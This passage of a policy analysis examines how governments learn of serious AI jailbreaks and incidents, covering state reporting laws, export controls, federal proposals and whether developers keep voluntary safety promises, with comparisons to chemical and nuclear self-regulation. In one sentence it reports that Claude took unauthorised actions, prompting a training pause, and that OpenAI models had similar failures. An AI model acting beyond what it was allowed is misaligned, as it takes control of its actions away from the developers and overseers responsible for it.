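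Voluntary federal guidance on reporting incidents could become binding in a similar way for companies that choose to follow it. Under SB 53, California may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal version is at least as strict. A developer that opts for the federal version then breaks state law if it doesn't comply with it. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal rules must also require independent audits, and New York requires a copy of each federal report at the same time.

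### Export controls

As of June 2026, export controls let the Commerce Department forbid a developer to supply a product to certain people without a licence, but they don't require the developer to report anything.

Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether their products are on it. The department can also tell one company by letter that a particular item needs a licence, for example because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. That requirement takes effect as soon as the company is notified. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules, and from the main statute under which companies challenge agency decisions in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit takes much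 longer than sending a letter. Someone who wilfully breaks the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The speed is useful if a dangerous model is about to reach a hostile army, but the department has published no test of how serious a jailbreak must be before it will act. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have included public thresholds for decades, such as the key length of encryption or the performance of computer hardware, even when the government kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests a public equivalent for AI, such as a list of the cyber abilities that would trigger a review. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for the weights of closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

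Export law is also poorly suited to the danger of jailbreaks, because it regulates who receives a product. The June letter restricted access by foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital repairing its own software could not have. A rule about jailbreaks would instead be based on what help the model gives and whether the developer can stop it.

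The AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power, but with more steps before the Commission can use it. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and discuss remedies with the developer, and the Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The process would be slower in an emergency, but the developer would have a chance to show, for example, that weaker models could do the same things.

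### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, or cancel them without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order that IAPP says seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding.

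The order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. A state could also decide that keeping its law was worth losing the broadband money. New York signed its law after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reports.

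The case for a single federal law is reasonable. A stolen model is a national security matter, and an emergency agency in Illinois is unlikely to know how to respond. If more states pass laws, developers could face dozens of definitions and deadlines. But the three existing state laws are similar enough that this burden is still small, and they already allow federal rules to substitute for their reporting requirements. If Congress cancelled them without replacing them, the EU would have a stronger legal right than any American government to hear about incidents at American developers.

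### Federal proposals

Several federal proposals would require more than the states do, including two bills that De Mooy describes. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Such notice would have been useful in June, when members of Congress had to ask officials after the fact why those officials had acted.

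Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that comes closest to covering jailbreaks. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require developers to report "failures of critical safeguards" as well as incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities or loss of control. A serious jailbreak is a safeguard failure whether or not anyone has used it to do harm, so the framework could cover the researcher's finding, which the state laws do not. It would need to define "critical", most obviously by using the draft severity ratings. MeriTalk reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

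*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, combines hazard levels with resident examiners. Under hazard levels, duties would increase with the danger, whereas SB 53 applies the same reporting rule to every model above its computing threshold. Resident examiners would work inside the companies they supervise, as federal examiners already do at the largest American banks. An examiner at Anthropic could have heard about Amazon's finding the day it arrived and watched the company's engineers compare it with what weaker models could do. The government would then depend much less on the developer's judgment of what was significant.

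The main danger of this arrangement is that examiners may come to defer to the companies they oversee, as has happened in banking. After the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Examiners who spend years among a developer's staff could likewise come to share its view of which jailbreaks are minor. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce that risk and let them compare how developers treat the same kind of jailbreak, though they would need months to learn each new developer's systems.

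## Do developers keep voluntary promises, and when do such promises work?

The statutes mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, so governments depend on voluntary promises to learn of a dangerous jailbreak before then. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked whether they kept some of them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that accepted the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on what it had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

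The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, and Apple, the last to sign, 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on safety practices, but companies that already took safety seriously were also more likely to join.

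The commitment on information sharing had four indicators.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Evidence in the company's own publications |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 | An agreement that let the US AI Safety Institute test its models |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 of 16 | Membership of the institute's consortium |
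| The forum shares information about risks | 7 of 16 | Mostly membership of the FMF |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments. That count may be too low, because a company that briefs officials in confidence has little reason to announce it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The two that passed may also have been scored too generously, because a testing agreement shows that a channel exists, but not that either company ever used it to report a jailbreak. The study therefore measures openness better than compliance, and it can't show how many companies would have done the same things without signing.

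Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits its other numbers, because with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't exceed 5 × 66.7 ÷ 16, or about 21%. Companies have good reason to keep security details secret, but they can say that they have a programme to catch insider threats without describing it, and only Anthropic had done so.

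Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be specific, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. They suggest, for example, that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done. On that schedule, Anthropic would report on its June promises by the end of December 2026.

### The Seoul commitments and the pledge to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

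It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. In February 2025 the watchdog the Midas Project found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). By December 2025 Meta and xAI were on METR's list of twelve companies with published policies, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai still lacked a full framework more than two years after the Seoul summit.

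Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague to tell whether companies had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check compliance, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission such reviews.

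Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained an unusually clear promise to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. It now publishes goals called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and grades its own progress, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer if the others kept going.

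Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it applied almost as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Competition tempts companies to release models too early, so a pledge that gives way to competition offers little protection when it matters most. Anthropic announced the change openly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause, which makes no exception for what competitors do. In July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page still listed the Seoul commitments beside the revised policy.

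The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

The institute's seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade among nine companies. On information sharing, they gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. These grades are expert opinions, and they don't cover Anthropic's four promises because the evidence was gathered only up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers also praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts and its models' behaviour specifications, which is different from telling officials about jailbreaks.

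Developers sometimes pause or delay training without having promised to. Anthropic paused some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after similar failures. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, says no security incident prompted that delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). These pauses set the companies back, but each company chose when its own would start and what would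 end it, so outsiders could not have counted on them.

### The June promises after five months

Anthropic has taken some visible steps that fit its June promises. The table compares them with what an official or a member of the public would need to know.

| Promise | Public signs by early December 2026 | What the signs leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Anthropic's July page names the US and British testing centres among its outside evaluators | How early the US government receives each new model |
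| Information sharing | A public channel for cyber jailbreaks; a disclosure in September about attempts at dangerous biological research | How many jailbreaks Anthropic reported, how quickly, and whether officials saw the September findings first |
| Joint research | Continued work with the testing centres | The size of the promised teams and computing allocation |
| Common industry bar | A draft severity scale; a signature on the September accord; work on a planned standards body | Whether any of this becomes a standard that companies must meet |

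Work on the common security standard is the easiest to see, because a draft is useless unless others can read it. There is little evidence on notification. On its transparency page, Anthropic matches its practices to older commitments, such as those from Seoul and the G7, but not to the June promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's friendlier tone in September suggests he was satisfied, although he may have been judging the company on other things.

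A later promise has been easier to track. In September, Amodei said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them by the end of November. OpenAI had pledged to do the same, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that it was allowing "at least some form" of them. Evaluators can tell whether they have access, whereas a promise to report "significant" jailbreaks gives no outsider a comparable way to check that it was kept.

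### Chemical plants

Older industries have longer records of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. For years members reported on their own progress without outside checks.

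In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare the programme's members with other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than was typical for their line of business when they joined, and then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

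Later research found mixed results. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a separate study they found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. One explanation is that a company suffers much of the harm from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. If so, voluntary promises should work better for jailbreaks that embarrass the developer than for warnings that mainly help its competitors.

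Outside checks seem to help. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires an independent auditor to certify each site. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest, even though the standard sets no emission limits. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s. Anthropic holds a certificate under a similar standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, but its audits examine a company's general procedures and wouldn't normally reveal whether Anthropic had told officials about a particular jailbreak.

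### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry's record is better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years, using teams that include engineers from other companies, and keeps the reports confidential. It also rates each plant and discloses the ratings at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those with badly run plants face pressure from their peers.

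Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Not all of this drop was due to INPO, because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also became stricter after the accident. Neither body caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found a large cavity in the reactor's lid in 2002.

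Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that nuclear operators policed one another because another serious accident anywhere could have closed them all. They also faced outside penalties, since the industry's insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings, and the NRC could shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the company a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

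AI developers share some of the operators' fear that one catastrophe could bring severe rules for everyone. But frontier developers compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by helping another plant run better. Developers also have no counterpart to INPO's inspectors or insurer, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has no powers like the NRC's. So far the developers' arrangements look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, though outside auditors under the September accord could bring them somewhat closer to INPO.

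### Is a promise made under export controls voluntary?

Anthropic's June promises were legally voluntary, but the company made them to a department that could ban its products, so it was less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests.

OpenAI faced milder pressure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model, and released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

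Pressure can lead a company to make promises it would not otherwise make. Suppose a developer believes that, without a promise, there is a 20% chance the government will impose a restriction costing it $500 million (both figures are invented). The developer gains from any promise that costs less than 20% of $500 million, or $100 million. If it later puts the chance at 2%, it loses money by keeping a promise that costs more than $10 million. A promise made under threat may therefore weaken as the threat fades, even if nobody at the company acts in bad faith.

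Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Anthropic faces such a threat but no such inspections. Frontier developers differ from factories, but the study suggests that regular visits from government evaluators would do more to get developers to keep the June promises than another warning from the Commerce Department.

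The department is also the only body with a direct way to enforce them, and its remedy is badly matched to most breaches. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak two weeks late, Lutnick could complain in private or take a product off the market, with few obvious options in between. Other bodies have weaker tools:

- The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but Anthropic made these promises to the government, and a breach might not mislead a customer.
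- Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can now sue if it makes false statements that affect the share price. Courts often dismiss such suits when the statement was vague, which rewards words like "significant" and "quickly".
- California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but Anthropic keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is the one it wrote to comply with state law, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, or in a blog post, would be harder for the state to enforce.

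Anthropic could fix much of this by copying its promise about jailbreaks into the compliance framework.

### Voluntary arrangements compared with statute

Speed is the most common argument for voluntary arrangements. Anthropic made its promises within three weeks of the June dispute, whereas the EU couldn't fine the developers of the most capable models until two years after it adopted its AI Act. But a promise made quickly can stay vague for years. More than three years after companies agreed to share information about attempts to get past their safeguards, they still haven't adopted a common way to rate jailbreaks.

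Developers also know the technical details better than legislators do. Both draft severity scales came from industry, and no statute contains anything comparable. But developers' promises can still be imprecise, as the studies of the White House commitments and the safety frameworks found.

Confidentiality matters for jailbreak reports, but a statute can provide it too, as California's does. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept its promise. INPO's reports were also confidential, but its insurer and the NRC knew enough about the findings to act on them.

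Voluntary promises are easy to revise. This is useful when jailbreak techniques change every month, but it also let Anthropic drop its pledge to pause. A company could keep this flexibility and still offer some assurance by promising to give notice before it weakens a commitment, so that governments have time to respond.

A statute can bind companies that would never volunteer, and the eight Seoul signatories without a published framework are good evidence that this matters. But strict law doesn't by itself make a company careful. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last of nine. It gathered its evidence before the EU could impose fines, though, so its next ranking will be a fairer test.

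People also say that a statute survives a change of management or government. Anthropic dropped its pledge without a change of management, since Amodei led the company both when it made the promise and when it removed it. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments of 2023, so a promise can outlast an executive order, at least on paper. Legislators can also narrow a statute, as New York's did before its law took effect, but they have to vote on the change in public.

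Enforcement depends on money and staff as well as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, as the Commerce Department's centre was then called, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. With a budget of $10 million a year, the centre might well miss deadlines. The institute also pointed out that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

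Due process is the weakest of the usual arguments for legislation in general, because the June controls were statutory and still gave Anthropic no hearing. A company gets a fair procedure only if legislators write one into the law, with a published test and a right of appeal.

Voluntary practices can also become the basis for law, because legislators can require what companies have already shown to be practical. California did this when it made safety frameworks mandatory for large developers.

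### What each side wants

Anthropic wanted binding rules before the Fable 5 dispute. Its proposed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, and that state laws would stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict. Amodei published a supporting essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models.

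Amodei went further on 30 November, writing that the government should be able to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. He also wrote that the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. According to InfoCom, Amodei argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Anthropic retreated from its own commitments in February, which is a fair example of this problem.

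OpenAI's position is less clear. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Five days later, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive would slow down without waiting for Congress. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on 30 November, hours after Amodei's. They called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that they proposed no way to enforce these limits and didn't mention government intervention.

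The Trump administration prefers voluntary controls. Trump compared the September accord to a constitution (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026)) and has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. But his administration has used compulsion when worried enough, as it did in June.

Critics on the right suspect Anthropic's motives. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that the company needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the June restrictions, calls the industry's plan for a standards body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A sympathetic article from Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), quotes his prediction that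 companies would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead. A deadline like the one in the proposed CAISI framework would prevent an endless queue, but it would also let untested models through whenever the evaluators fell behind. Anthropic may well profit from regulation, which is a reason to examine where a law sets its thresholds, but this doesn't show that voluntary promises are enough.

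Critics on the left think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's essay shared some of his aims.

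The November elections made a federal law more likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They think the states may still move faster than Congress. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto any that Congress passes, so a binding rule on jailbreaks would need Republican support.
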